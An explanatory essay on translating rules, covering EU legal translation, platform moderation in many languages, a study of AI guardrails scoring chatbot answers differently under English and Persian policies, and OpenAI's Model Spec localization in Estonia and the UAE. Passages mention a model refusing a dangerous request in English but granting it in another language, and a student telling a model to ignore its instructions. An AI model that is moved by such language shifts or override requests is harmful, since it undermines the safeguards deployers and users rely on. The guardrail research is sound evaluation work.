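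The Council treated all of these as "obvious errors". Under this procedure, Parliament doesn't vote again. The Council gave governments eight days to comment in most of these rounds and three in December 2025. The corrections need checking too. The Slovenian one from December replaces the term for "high-impact capabilities" in a recital, then prints a revised sentence from the same recital that still uses the old term.

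Professional translators and lawyer-linguists missed these mistakes despite months of preparation. That should lower expectations of any company that translates its rules faster and with fewer people. But the EU publishes each correction with the old and new wording, so anyone can see what changed. Meta has not published anything comparable for the Amharic slur or the Arabic "telephone calls" that reviewers found in its rules.

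### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The EU also regulates the languages in which private companies publish their rules. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish their terms and conditions in the official languages of every member state where they offer their services. The terms must explain in clear and intelligible language how the company moderates content. A translation as poor as Facebook's Amharic rules would probably not meet that requirement, but the act does not cover Amharic. The act also does not make a platform's language versions equally authentic or require anyone like a lawyer-linguist to compare them.

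These platforms must also report, twice a year, how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what linguistic expertise they have. They must also give indicators of how accurate their automated systems are in each of these languages. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic or Persian, but this law doesn't oblige Meta to publish such figures for them because neither is an official EU language.

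In the first reports, from autumn 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German, 52 in French, two in Italian, and one each in Dutch and Polish. TikTok had 6,125 moderators for the EU, 869 of them for German. In May 2024, the Commission demanded information from X because X's next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators and coverage of seven EU languages instead of 11. Both companies have reported since, so these numbers don't describe their current staff.

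Such counts are only a rough guide to quality. One Dutch-speaking moderator is clearly too few for a country of 18 million people if every reported post needs a human decision, but the count doesn't show how many posts software handles. A company may also count a trilingual moderator three times. It could employ hundreds of German speakers who all misunderstand the same English instruction.

### Why a company may prefer one source version

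The EU has estimated that all its translation and interpreting costs less than 1% of its budget, or about two euros a year for each resident. It can spread that cost over laws that stay in force for years. Facebook publishes its rules in more than three times as many languages as the EU uses for its laws, and would struggle to find lawyer-linguists for some of those languages.

Frequent changes make the EU's method even harder to copy. The AI Act came out in July 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended it two years later. In April 2026, the Council of the European Union was still correcting paragraph numbers in the Spanish and Dutch texts of the original. Facebook has changed its rules and training slides far more often. If it used the EU's method, it would often replace a sentence before anyone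 had found the mistake in its translation. It would also have to delay urgent changes, for example during a war, until every version was ready.

Equally valid texts also require someone with the authority and time to reconcile them. Judges can spend months comparing language versions of a law, but a moderator has only seconds to judge a post. The Oversight Board has compared versions of Meta's rules, as it did for the Taliban post, but it hears only a tiny share of disputes. Without a court, each office would be free to follow its own version. This is a good reason for Meta to keep one authoritative version of its moderators' guidance.

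Comparing versions also can't reveal a mistake that they all share, such as a faithfully translated copy of Facebook's misstatement of Indian law.

A company can keep one source version of its rules and still protect users who rely on a translation. It could decline to penalise someone whose post complied with the rules in their own language, and correct the translation afterwards. It might still remove a dangerous post, but without a strike or suspension. Under such a policy, Meta would bear more of the consequences of its late translations and would have a stronger reason to look for errors before its users found them.

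## An AI safety filter given the same policy in English and in Persian

A translated policy is easier to test on guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of an AI system, than on human moderators. A moderator who has judged a post under the English rule will remember that decision when judging it again under the translation, while a guardrail need not carry anything over from one check to the next. Pakzad and Nissani (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, gave three guardrails the same policy in English and in Persian (Farsi) and had them judge the same chatbot answers. Two of the three often gave an answer a very different score or the opposite verdict when only the language of the policy changed.

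### How a guardrail reads a policy

Many guardrails sort text into categories that their developer fixed in advance, such as violence or self-harm. According to *Introducing any-guardrail*, a post by the software company Mozilla.ai, one of the biggest complaints about guardrails is that these categories often don't match a company's own situation. For example, Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a Persian answer that told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. This advice could lead the Iranian government to someone who had fled it, but a general filter would probably let it through because it contains no violence or obscenity.

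Other guardrails read a policy that the deployer has written. They work roughly like this:

1. The deployer writes rules in ordinary sentences, often with a scale that explains what each score means.
2. A user asks a question, and the chatbot drafts an answer.
3. The deployer's software puts the policy, the question and the answer into one prompt and sends it to the guardrail.
4. The guardrail returns a score or a verdict, usually with reasons.
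5. The software shows the answer, blocks it or passes it to a person, depending on the score.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of this kind that returns four lines: whether the text is safe in general, whether it breaks the deployer's rules, which rules it breaks, and why. The reason is always in English.

A deployer can change a guardrail's rules by editing a sentence in its policy, without training a new model. The policy, the question and the answer can also be in different languages. An aid agency that serves Iranians could give its guardrail a Persian policy, which its Persian-speaking staff could check, or an English one, like the policy Meta gives its Urdu-speaking moderators. If the guardrail understood both versions equally well, an answer would get the same score with either one.

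### The asylum experiment

Pakzad and Nissani's policy covered six subjects, including accuracy, safety, tone and discrimination. It required answers to show awareness of the dangers asylum seekers face, such as detention, and to acknowledge that procedures vary by region. Answers on medical or legal matters had to recommend seeing a professional.

The researchers wrote 30 questions in English and paired each with a Persian translation that a person had checked. An asylum seeker might ask a chatbot these questions, or an official might use them to prepare an interview. In one, a user asks whether relatives in Iran can send money for school fees in cryptocurrency, and which sanctions exemptions apply. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) each answered all 60 questions, for a total of 180 answers.

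Each guardrail then judged every answer under both versions of the policy. FlowJudge gave scores from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, with higher scores for answers that followed the policy better. The third guardrail, OpenAI's small general-purpose model GPT-5-nano, could only pass or fail an answer. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Persian and knows the asylum system from personal experience and research, also scored the answers by hand.

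To exclude minor differences, Pakzad and Nissani counted a case only if the score changed by at least two points when the policy switched languages. For GPT-5-nano, they counted every reversed verdict.

| Model that wrote the 60 answers | Glider | FlowJudge | GPT-5-nano (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral Small | 32 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 2 | 8 |

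Glider's score therefore moved by half the length of its scale or more in 78 of 180 cases. The averages show which way the scores went:

| Answers | Human, 0–4 | Glider, English policy | Glider, Persian policy | Human, 1–5 | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Persian policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, in Persian | 3.55 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 |
| Gemini, in English | 3.62 | 2.62 | 2.00 | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 |
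| GPT-4o, in Persian | 2.93 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o, in English | 3.06 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral, in Persian | 2.36 | 2.06 | 1.68 | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 |
| Mistral, in English | 3.30 | 2.46 | 1.26 | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 |

Glider was harsher under the Persian policy in five of the six rows. The exception was GPT-4o's Persian answers, although Pakzad and Nissani write that Glider's scores were "consistently higher" under the English policy. FlowJudge was more lenient under the Persian policy in every row except Gemini's Persian answers. Both guardrails' scores were further from the human rater's under the Persian policy in five of the six rows.

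The largest difference was in Glider's scores for Mistral's English answers, which averaged 2.46 under the English policy and 1.26 under the Persian one. A deployer that blocked everything below 2 would probably have blocked many more of these answers after translating its policy. It might also have chosen a different chatbot, because Glider scored Mistral's English answers above GPT-4o's under the English policy, as the human rater did, but well below them under the Persian policy.

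Greater strictness in Persian only partly explains Glider's behaviour. The 24 large changes to its scores for GPT-4o's answers add up to at least 48 points of movement, but the total for all 60 answers fell by only about eight points, so rises must have cancelled out most of the falls. A deployer could correct for a guardrail that was uniformly stricter in Persian by lowering the passing score, but that wouldn't fix scores that move in both directions.

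GPT-5-nano's results also depended on the language of the answers. It failed 11 of Mistral's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Persian one. Across all three chatbots, it failed 18 of 90 English answers under the English policy and 7 under the Persian one. It failed 11 Persian answers under the English policy and 13 under the Persian one, so the translated policy made it slightly stricter on those answers.

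The human rater would have passed all of Mistral's English answers, which seems to favour the Persian policy. But Pakzad and Nissani counted an answer as a human pass if it had up to three violations, while GPT-5-nano could fail an answer for a single one, so some of the 11 fails it gave may have been correct.

### Why FlowJudge changed so little

FlowJudge made only three large changes in 180 cases. Pakzad and Nissani suspect that this stability reflects "broad leniency", and their table supports this. FlowJudge may have understood both versions of the policy, but stability alone doesn't show that, because a useless guardrail that gave every answer a 5 would make no changes at all.

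FlowJudge's average scores under the Persian policy range from 4.56 to 4.96, while the human rater's range from 3.55 to 4.53. An average of 4.96 means almost every answer got full marks. The human rater found clear differences between the chatbots' Persian answers and ranked Gemini first and Mistral last, whereas FlowJudge ranked Mistral first under the Persian policy.

FlowJudge also seems to have missed faults in Persian answers even when it had the policy in English. The human rater scored GPT-4o's and Mistral's Persian answers lower than their English ones, but FlowJudge scored the Persian answers higher. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that other models acting as graders gave the same content different scores depending on its language, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

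The two-point threshold also misses some of FlowJudge's changes. FlowJudge's average score for Mistral's 30 English answers rose by 0.66 under the Persian policy, or about 20 points in total, although only one of Mistral's 60 answers moved by two points or more. At least half of the 30 answers must therefore have gained exactly one point. Most answers get a 4 or a 5, so one point is most of the difference between a good answer and a poor one.

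### Reasons that did not match the answers

Under the Persian policy, Glider often criticised answers for things they didn't contain, which makes reading its reasons a less reliable way for a deployer to catch bad scores. It marked one answer down for misrepresenting "Qadiran" as a "Mujtahid" (an Islamic legal scholar) and "Shahid" as a "Pak", but none of these words appeared in the answer. Another explanation treated the user as Syrian, although the question mentioned no nationality. FlowJudge called one answer dangerous for discouraging medical help, which the answer had not done. Pakzad and Nissani found such inventions more often when the policy, or the question and answer, were in Persian, but they don't say how many they found.

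GPT-5-nano sometimes confused the question with the answer, especially in Persian. One user had heard that asylum seekers in Croatia must unlock their phones for the authorities, and was thinking of buying a new phone and opening new accounts. GPT-5-nano failed Gemini's answer on the grounds that it explained how to evade law enforcement with burner phones and new accounts. The user had already mentioned most of this, so it is unclear how much of the objection was to the answer itself.

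A guardrail that can't look up facts can't enforce a policy's accuracy requirement in any language, but these guardrails judged accuracy anyway. When an Iranian in Milan asked how many days there were to appeal a rejected asylum claim, the chatbots gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their Persian and English answers were inconsistent. FlowJudge still described an answer as factual and fully compliant.

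Pakzad's team has since tried guardrails that can search the web. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a conference session in June 2026 where 35 participants compared guardrails with and without search tools. The two kinds agreed on 90% of verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in every run, while GPT-5-nano rarely used its tools, so giving a guardrail a search function doesn't ensure that it will use it. The session did not compare policy languages, but the team plans further tests that pair English with Persian and English with Spanish.

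An earlier project found similar faults in a different AI grader. Eight linguists from Respond Crisis Translation made 655 evaluations of answers from the same three chatbots in Arabic, Persian, Pashto and Kurdish, and a grader based on Gemini evaluated the same answers. The linguists noted differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases and the grader in 159. In several cases the grader reported a safety warning that the answer didn't contain. The linguists often answered "unsure" when asked about fairness, but the grader never did.

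### How far the result can be trusted

Language models can give different scores to the same text on different runs, and the experiment didn't measure this variation. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider and FlowJudge only once because they lacked time and computer memory. They ran GPT-5-nano three times but published only the average number of reversals, not how often its verdicts changed between runs when the policy stayed in English. Without a measure of this variation for each model, nobody can say how many of the 6, 13 and 8 reversals the translation caused.

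A second control would be to reword the policy in English and count how many scores change. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) cites studies in which models responded differently when English instructions were reworded or reformatted without changing their meaning. If Glider changed its score in 20 of 60 cases after an English rewording, most of its apparent trouble with Persian would be due to a general sensitivity to wording. Random variation seems unlikely to explain everything, though, because on its own it would not readily halve Glider's average score for Mistral's English answers.

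Pakzad and Nissani call the two versions of their policy "semantically identical" but report no independent check. One of them is fluent in Persian, so a gross error like Facebook's "telephone calls" is unlikely, but a smaller shift in meaning could still affect the scores. If the Persian word for "acknowledge" implied a longer explanation than the English does, lower scores under the Persian rule would be correct. The researchers published both texts, so other Persian speakers can compare them.

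The human scores can't show whether translation changed the policy's meaning, because the rater scored each answer once and assumed that both versions meant the same. Scores from someone who read only the Persian policy would have been a better test. The rater was also one of the researchers, and no second person scored the answers. This weakens the finding that the filter scored more accurately with the English policy. It doesn't affect the count of filter scores that changed with the policy's language, because that count doesn't use the human scores.

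The human averages on the two scales also don't quite match. Subtracting one point from the average on the 1–5 scale should give the average on the 0–4 scale, but the results differ by 0.09 to 0.27. The rater may have scored the answers twice, or each guardrail may have received a fresh set of answers. If the answers were fresh, the comparison between Glider and FlowJudge is less exact than it appears in the table, but the comparison between policy languages is unaffected.

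Two of the guardrails, Glider and FlowJudge, were very small. Glider has 3.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and its developers tuned it from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024, *GLIDER*). FlowJudge has the same size and base. NVIDIA's *phi 3 5 mini* lists 23 languages that the base model supports, including Arabic but not Persian. Deshpande and colleagues found that Glider kept its base model's skill in other languages after tuning, but that is little help in Persian, which the base model doesn't officially support.

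Poor Persian is thus a likely cause of Glider's errors, but it can't explain why FlowJudge, which was built on the same base model, erred in the other direction. The later tuning or the different prompts and scales must have contributed. Deshpande and colleagues built Glider for scales of 0–1, 1–3 and 1–5, while Pakzad and Nissani used 0–4. The unfamiliar scale may have lowered Glider's scores generally, though it was the same for both versions of the policy.

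### Translated instructions in other experiments

Several other research teams have translated a model's instructions while leaving the text it judges unchanged. Most studied the quality of answers rather than their safety, but the task is similar, since the model reads written criteria and gives a score.

Mehrabi and colleagues come closest to the asylum experiment, and they included Persian. They had four models grade translations, summaries and answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with the instructions and criteria either in English or in the language of the text. When the instructions changed from English to Persian, the average score for Persian texts changed as follows:

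| Model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −1.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.25 |

These models are about seven to nineteen times the size of Glider, and their scores also moved in opposite directions. The researchers had verified the Persian instructions, so a bad translation is a less likely explanation than in the asylum experiment. The Persian texts were all references written by people and should have scored high, so the fall in Aya's scores was probably a mistake. The rise in Gemma's may have been a correction, because its scores under the English instructions were unusually low.

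The two sets of instructions may differ in more than language. In the examples Mehrabi and colleagues print, the English version calls the model "an evaluator" and asks for a score on each criterion first, while the Catalan version calls it an expert and asks only for an overall score. If the Persian version differed in the same way, some of the change came from the wording.

The best evidence on safety rules comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten African languages. It started from questions written by doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke them. The researchers translated everything with Google Translate and discarded pairs with low quality scores. They then gave each model they tested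 the African-language conversations, once with the English policy and once with the translated one.

The table gives F1 scores for some of the models that accept a policy as input. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms.

| Model | English policy | Translated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 84.9 | 78.3 |
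| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen (8B) | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 67.8 | 75.4 |

Eight of the ten such models did worse with the translated policy, and only the two at the bottom of the table did better. These scores measure accuracy against known violations, so they show more than a change in strictness. Faulty translations probably account for part of the decline, since native speakers checked only 20 pairs in each of four languages. But every model read the same translations, so translation errors alone can't explain why the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost nearly 30 points and DeepSeek fewer than three.

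DeepSeek was by far the largest model in the study, which suggests that stronger models may handle a translated policy better. But the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost far more than the smaller one. Results from these 2025 models are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

English instructions usually worked better in other studies too. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) found that models graded Spanish and Basque answers more accurately when the criteria stayed in English, and this held even for models trained on translated criteria. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) used English instructions for all its languages because earlier work had found that they performed better.

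But English criteria may be unfair to answers in other languages. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that translating the criteria for a test of health advice into Spanish raised the average grade of Spanish answers. It also cites a Japanese study in which English criteria penalised acceptable Japanese answers, because many of the criteria assumed conditions that didn't apply in Japan. The Spanish result came from an exploratory check, and higher grades aren't necessarily more accurate. FlowJudge's scores also rose under the Persian policy, which moved them further from the human rater's scores.

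The language of instructions also affects whether a chatbot answers. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Swiss criminal judgments and found that refusals to translate or summarise a passage varied with the language of the request and of the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model).

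Commercial models are also sensitive to language, though this evidence concerns the language of the material they judge, not that of the policy. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) asked four of them which of two answers followed an instruction better. When Yin put the instruction and answers into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English, the models changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their choices. They were most accurate in English but were not biased towards it. Given an English answer and its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie, and when they did choose, they chose the Chinese more often.

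The results agree with Pakzad and Nissani's finding that translating instructions can raise or lower scores, depending on the model. English was the safer choice in most of the experiments, but not for every model.

Persian-speaking staff at an agency that serves Iranians can check a Persian policy more easily, but the agency's guardrail may apply the English one more accurately. The agency can't choose a version based on tests of a different guardrail, since even two guardrails built on the same base model moved in opposite directions when the policy's language changed. Pakzad and Nissani suggest adding examples in each language to the policy and stating in it that its language should not affect the score. They have not yet tested either change, and a guardrail may be unable to follow the instruction to disregard the policy's language.

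## Adapting AI model specifications to countries and languages

A deployer's guardrail policy covers one product, but the model underneath also follows its developer's specification, which applies in every country where people use the model. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, and Anthropic's, called a constitution, are both in English. In February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on how far it will adapt its models to individual countries. By then it was testing an adapted version in Estonian schools and working on another for the United Arab Emirates.

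### Who needs a translation

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), although most of the Spec is instructions to "the assistant". OpenAI trains its models towards the behaviour the Spec describes. This training doesn't require an Estonian translation if rules learned in English also govern a model's answers in Estonian. If they don't, the model may refuse a dangerous request in English and grant it in Estonian. Estonian training examples and tests would probably do more to correct this than a translated Spec. One clause treats other languages as a possible disguise for forbidden content, which remains forbidden if a model writes it backwards, in cipher or "in another language". OpenAI evidently wants the same limits everywhere, but the clause doesn't help with words whose meaning differs between languages.

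People who rate a model's answers with only an English specification are in much the same position as Meta's Urdu-speaking moderators. Raters' mistakes can do more damage, though, because developers train models on the ratings, so a misreading that several raters share can influence all the model's answers in their language. Raters probably need translated definitions and examples more than a translation of the whole text. When another model does the rating, translating its instructions can change the scores, as the Persian policy experiment showed.

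A deployer has to know which of the AI company's rules it can change. Without a translation, the manager of the Cairo bank's chatbot may write an Arabic instruction that the model will never follow, or keep a default that the bank could have switched off. A literal translation could also mislead, because the Model Spec uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, which is close to what EU law calls a "deployer". The usual German and Arabic words for "developer" would suggest OpenAI itself, so the bank's staff could conclude that the passages about developers don't apply to them.

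OpenAI publishes its Model Spec partly so that users can tell whether an answer they dislike is a mistake or what OpenAI intended. Someone who can't read the Spec can complain that an answer was bad, but not that it broke OpenAI's own rules. Regulators are less affected because they can pay translators, but they still need to know which dated version was in force and whether OpenAI will stand by a translation.

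OpenAI has partly settled which text applies when a translation of its Model Spec differs from the English. It instructs each model to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and to ignore any "alternative versions", which would presumably include such a translation. The Model Spec therefore works like Meta's rules, where the US English version prevails, and not like an EU law, where every official language version is equally authentic.

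### Levels of authority and local law

The Model Spec ranks instructions so that a model can settle conflicts between them. The table follows the October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI updated the text in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on law or localization.

| Level | Who can set or change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | only OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | don't help with illicit behaviour |
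| System | OpenAI, including through messages for one product or group of users | comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | deployers | inform people about legal or medical questions, but leave definitive advice to professionals |
| User | users and deployers, by explicit instruction | present facts from an objective point of view |
| Guideline | users and deployers, even by implication | don't avoid a topic because it is controversial |

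The first Spec, in 2024, already had a rule called "Comply with applicable laws" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). The 2025 version puts this rule at system level, so OpenAI can apply it differently from country to country, but deployers and users can't switch it off. The rule covers "applicable local law for local deployments", within limits OpenAI calls its red lines. If a law requires the model to omit something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. It must also point out anything it added for legal reasons.

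These notices would clearly improve on Facebook's practice in India, where users couldn't learn from the public rules which posts moderators were looking for. But if the company's summary of the law is wrong, the notice will be wrong too. A chatbot working from a summary like Facebook's slide on religious insults would misstate Indian law to users in India. The rule requires the model to give a reason but not to cite a statute. A citation would let a lawyer or a curious user check the claim.

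It is easy to keep a rule's subject but drop its condition, as Facebook's slide did. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where users who ask about gay rights might get a message that their request violates the law. But a ban on promoting something doesn't normally ban questions about it, so the message would make the same mistake.

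The rule also doesn't cover cases where a government objects to the notice itself. Officials who ban a subject may not want a chatbot to keep telling users about the ban.

### OpenAI's localization policy

In OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on February 6, the company explained how it would apply these rules to national versions. Governments had told OpenAI that they wanted AI they could build with the company, "not just systems translated into their language". OpenAI set limits for all such versions:

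- It won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance.
- It won't allow their use for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic processes.
- It will protect people's privacy when they use its models.

OpenAI promised more for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localization "may affect language or tone" but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". Users will also get the notices about omissions made for legal reasons.

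The policy's summary of a passage in the Spec differs slightly from the original. In the Spec, OpenAI says that localization should never override a principle above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The corresponding sentence in the policy omits this exception, although the policy deals with legal omissions a few lines later. The policy also refers to "binding rules" instead of principles above guideline level. A reader could take this to mean only the rules at root and system level, which OpenAI elsewhere calls "hard rules" and which don't include objectivity. OpenAI avoided this misunderstanding by naming objectivity explicitly, but a translator looking for an equivalent of "binding" would need to know that the term covers more than the hard rules.

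OpenAI's staff face a similar task when they write the Spec. The company said in March 2026 that "a lot of Model Spec-writing is really translation", by which it meant turning existing policy work into simpler and more consistent text. The Spec doesn't contain every internal policy distinction either, so the public text and OpenAI's more detailed policies could diverge over time, as Facebook's did.

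Limiting localization to guideline-level changes leaves a gap. "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so on a literal reading localization may override it. That guideline includes an example about Tiananmen Square, in which OpenAI rejects both a polite refusal to discuss the matter and an evasive answer that calls the square a site of important events without mentioning the protests or the massacre of 1989. The higher-ranking rule on objectivity would still count against the evasive answer, and another passage describes refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering users. A national version that avoided a subject would therefore probably break the Spec, but these other passages would protect the user, rather than the guideline written for exactly this case.

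### The Estonian pilot

Estonia's version is part of a national programme called AI Leap. Its pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The programme faced a legal obstacle that no translation of the Model Spec could have removed. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until Estonia amended its law in December 2025, so students got the app only in late January 2026.

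Estonia's education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI built the app on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education product, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. OpenAI says the app incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Writing in Catalan, Fàbregas Gomis (2026) described it in *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes* as a ChatGPT that asks questions.

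An app that answers a question with another question gives the student less information than ordinary ChatGPT would, so OpenAI's phrase "language or tone" is too narrow to describe its own pilot. The Model Spec allows an app to withhold information this way. In one of its examples, a deployer tells the model to give a ninth-grade student hints instead of the solution to an algebra problem. When the student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the approved answer offers another hint. Withholding the solution doesn't slant any facts. A literal translation of the policy would therefore mislead Estonian teachers about what they may change.

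The app scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report that OpenAI published in November. The score doesn't show whether the app was adapted well to Estonia, since people may dislike any AI that asks questions. OpenAI warns that satisfaction and usage are not evidence of learning, which the report does not yet measure. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* presents an independent analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics of the programme's wider risks, including data use and the role of technology companies. Estonia is extending the programme to vocational schools.

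### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI officials said it was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI was not known to have agreed to this, and the details were still open. Everyone else in the country would keep the global ChatGPT, with changes and notices only where Emirati law required them.

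A government chatbot with a political line would fit badly with OpenAI's description of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for partnerships with governments. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company called the programme "rooted in democratic values" and named the UAE as its first partner. Abu Dhabi signed further agreements with OpenAI on government services and education in November 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

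OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts may not apply to the Estonian or the Emirati version, because it covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages deployers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but does not require it. The principles are therefore probably optional for an app built on ChatGPT Edu or a chatbot for a government's own use. Nothing suggests that Estonia has used this freedom to slant answers. The UAE would have more reason to do so. The main safeguard there would be the red line against manipulation, which applies everywhere but is much vaguer than a rule about the balance of facts.

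The way a local rule is added to a model also affects how easily outsiders can review it. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets through additional training. A reviewer can read, translate and object to a rule that a deployer writes as an instruction, but outsiders can find a rule that OpenAI trains into the model only by asking many questions and comparing the answers with those of the global version. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages, its own standing instructions to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but that commitment doesn't mention training. The February promise is broad enough to include training, but again only in consumer products.

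### Separating tone from substance

Iran has controlled Greater Tunb, a small island near the Strait of Hormuz, since 1971, and the UAE claims it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whose island it is. These invented answers adapt a neutral one step by step to an Emirati audience:

| Answer | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "Iran controls the island, and the UAE claims it", in formal Arabic | nothing yet |
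| the same sentence in friendly Emirati dialect | tone |
| the same sentence, placing the island in "the Arabian Gulf" | a name, though one to which many Iranians object |
| "It is an Emirati island that Iran has occupied since 1971" | substance, because the answer now takes the UAE's side |
| the neutral sentence, followed by three arguments for the UAE's claim and none for Iran's | balance, even if every argument is accurate |

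A chatbot can switch to a local dialect without harm, but choosing a name for the sea between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula is harder, because the chatbot has to call it something. "Arabian Gulf" is the usual name in Arabic, and an Arabic answer that used "Persian Gulf" would seem to take Iran's side. Using the usual name in each language might be a sensible rule, though two users would then get different names for the same sea, and each could see the other's version as biased. OpenAI's distinction between language and substance doesn't settle which name to use.

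Calling the island "occupied" answers the user's question, because a country can't occupy its own territory. Emirati officials use the word routinely, and a reviewer who approved every change that affected "only the wording" would let it through. It would be safer to ask whether readers of the local version would come away with a different belief about who owns the island.

One of OpenAI's own examples also mixes tone and substance. A user asks what a jirga is (a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan). The approved answer calls its decisions locally trusted and notes that some conflict with human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace jirgas, and labels it "judgmental". More respectful wording would not fix the rejected answer, because the problem is that it gives an opinion. Someone who had suffered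 from a jirga's ruling might also find the approved answer too kind. Localization teams in Kabul and London could both believe they had changed only the tone and still disagree about how much criticism to include.

### Official translations of the Model Spec

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish an official translation of the full Model Spec. It has given up copyright in the text, so anyone may translate it. A copy on the Chinese developer site CSDN is partly in Chinese. Unofficial copies can help readers, but they may be out of date, and OpenAI doesn't vouch for them.

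OpenAI has left even its announcements about the Spec largely in English. The Georgian version of OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* has Georgian headings above English paragraphs, including those that explain the order of authority. Only the closing section is fully in Georgian. In it, OpenAI says it will no longer write a blog post about each update and directs readers to follow changes on the Spec's website, where the text is in English.

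The Irish version also has a translated heading above English text, as do pages in Maltese, Somali, Punjabi and Gujarati. On the Armenian page about OpenAI's approach to the Spec, the note that a link opens in a new window is in Armenian, but the rule the link explains is in English. The missing translations matter little to Irish speakers, nearly all of whom read English, but much more to people who know only Somali or Punjabi.

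The few translated sentences differ in their terms. The Irish page translates the name of the Model Spec, while the Georgian page keeps it in English. The Irish text translates "alignment", which means making AI systems act as people intend, as *ailíniú*, a word for lining things up. The Georgian text uses *gasworeba*, which ordinarily means straightening or correcting, so a newcomer could think OpenAI was repairing a faulty product.

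OpenAI is expanding its translation work, but so far mostly for text other than model specifications. Slator describes a vacancy for a localization manager who would oversee marketing campaigns, subtitles, push notifications and app store pages. AI would help check the results, and people would make the final decisions. The advertisement emphasizes terminology, which would be useful experience for translating a specification, but the duties Slator lists don't include policy documents.

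Anyone who translated the whole Spec would also have to adapt its examples. In one, a suicidal user in the United States gets the number 988, which would be useless to someone in Tallinn. OpenAI marks the example as American and wants crisis resources to suit the user's location if possible, so a translator has reason to replace the number. In another example, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here?" in German. In a German version, the user would have to ask for the phrase in another language. The tooth fairy example raises a smaller problem in Spain, where a mouse collects children's teeth. In all three examples, the translator can change the details without changing what the model should do.

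### Reasons and examples in other developers' rules

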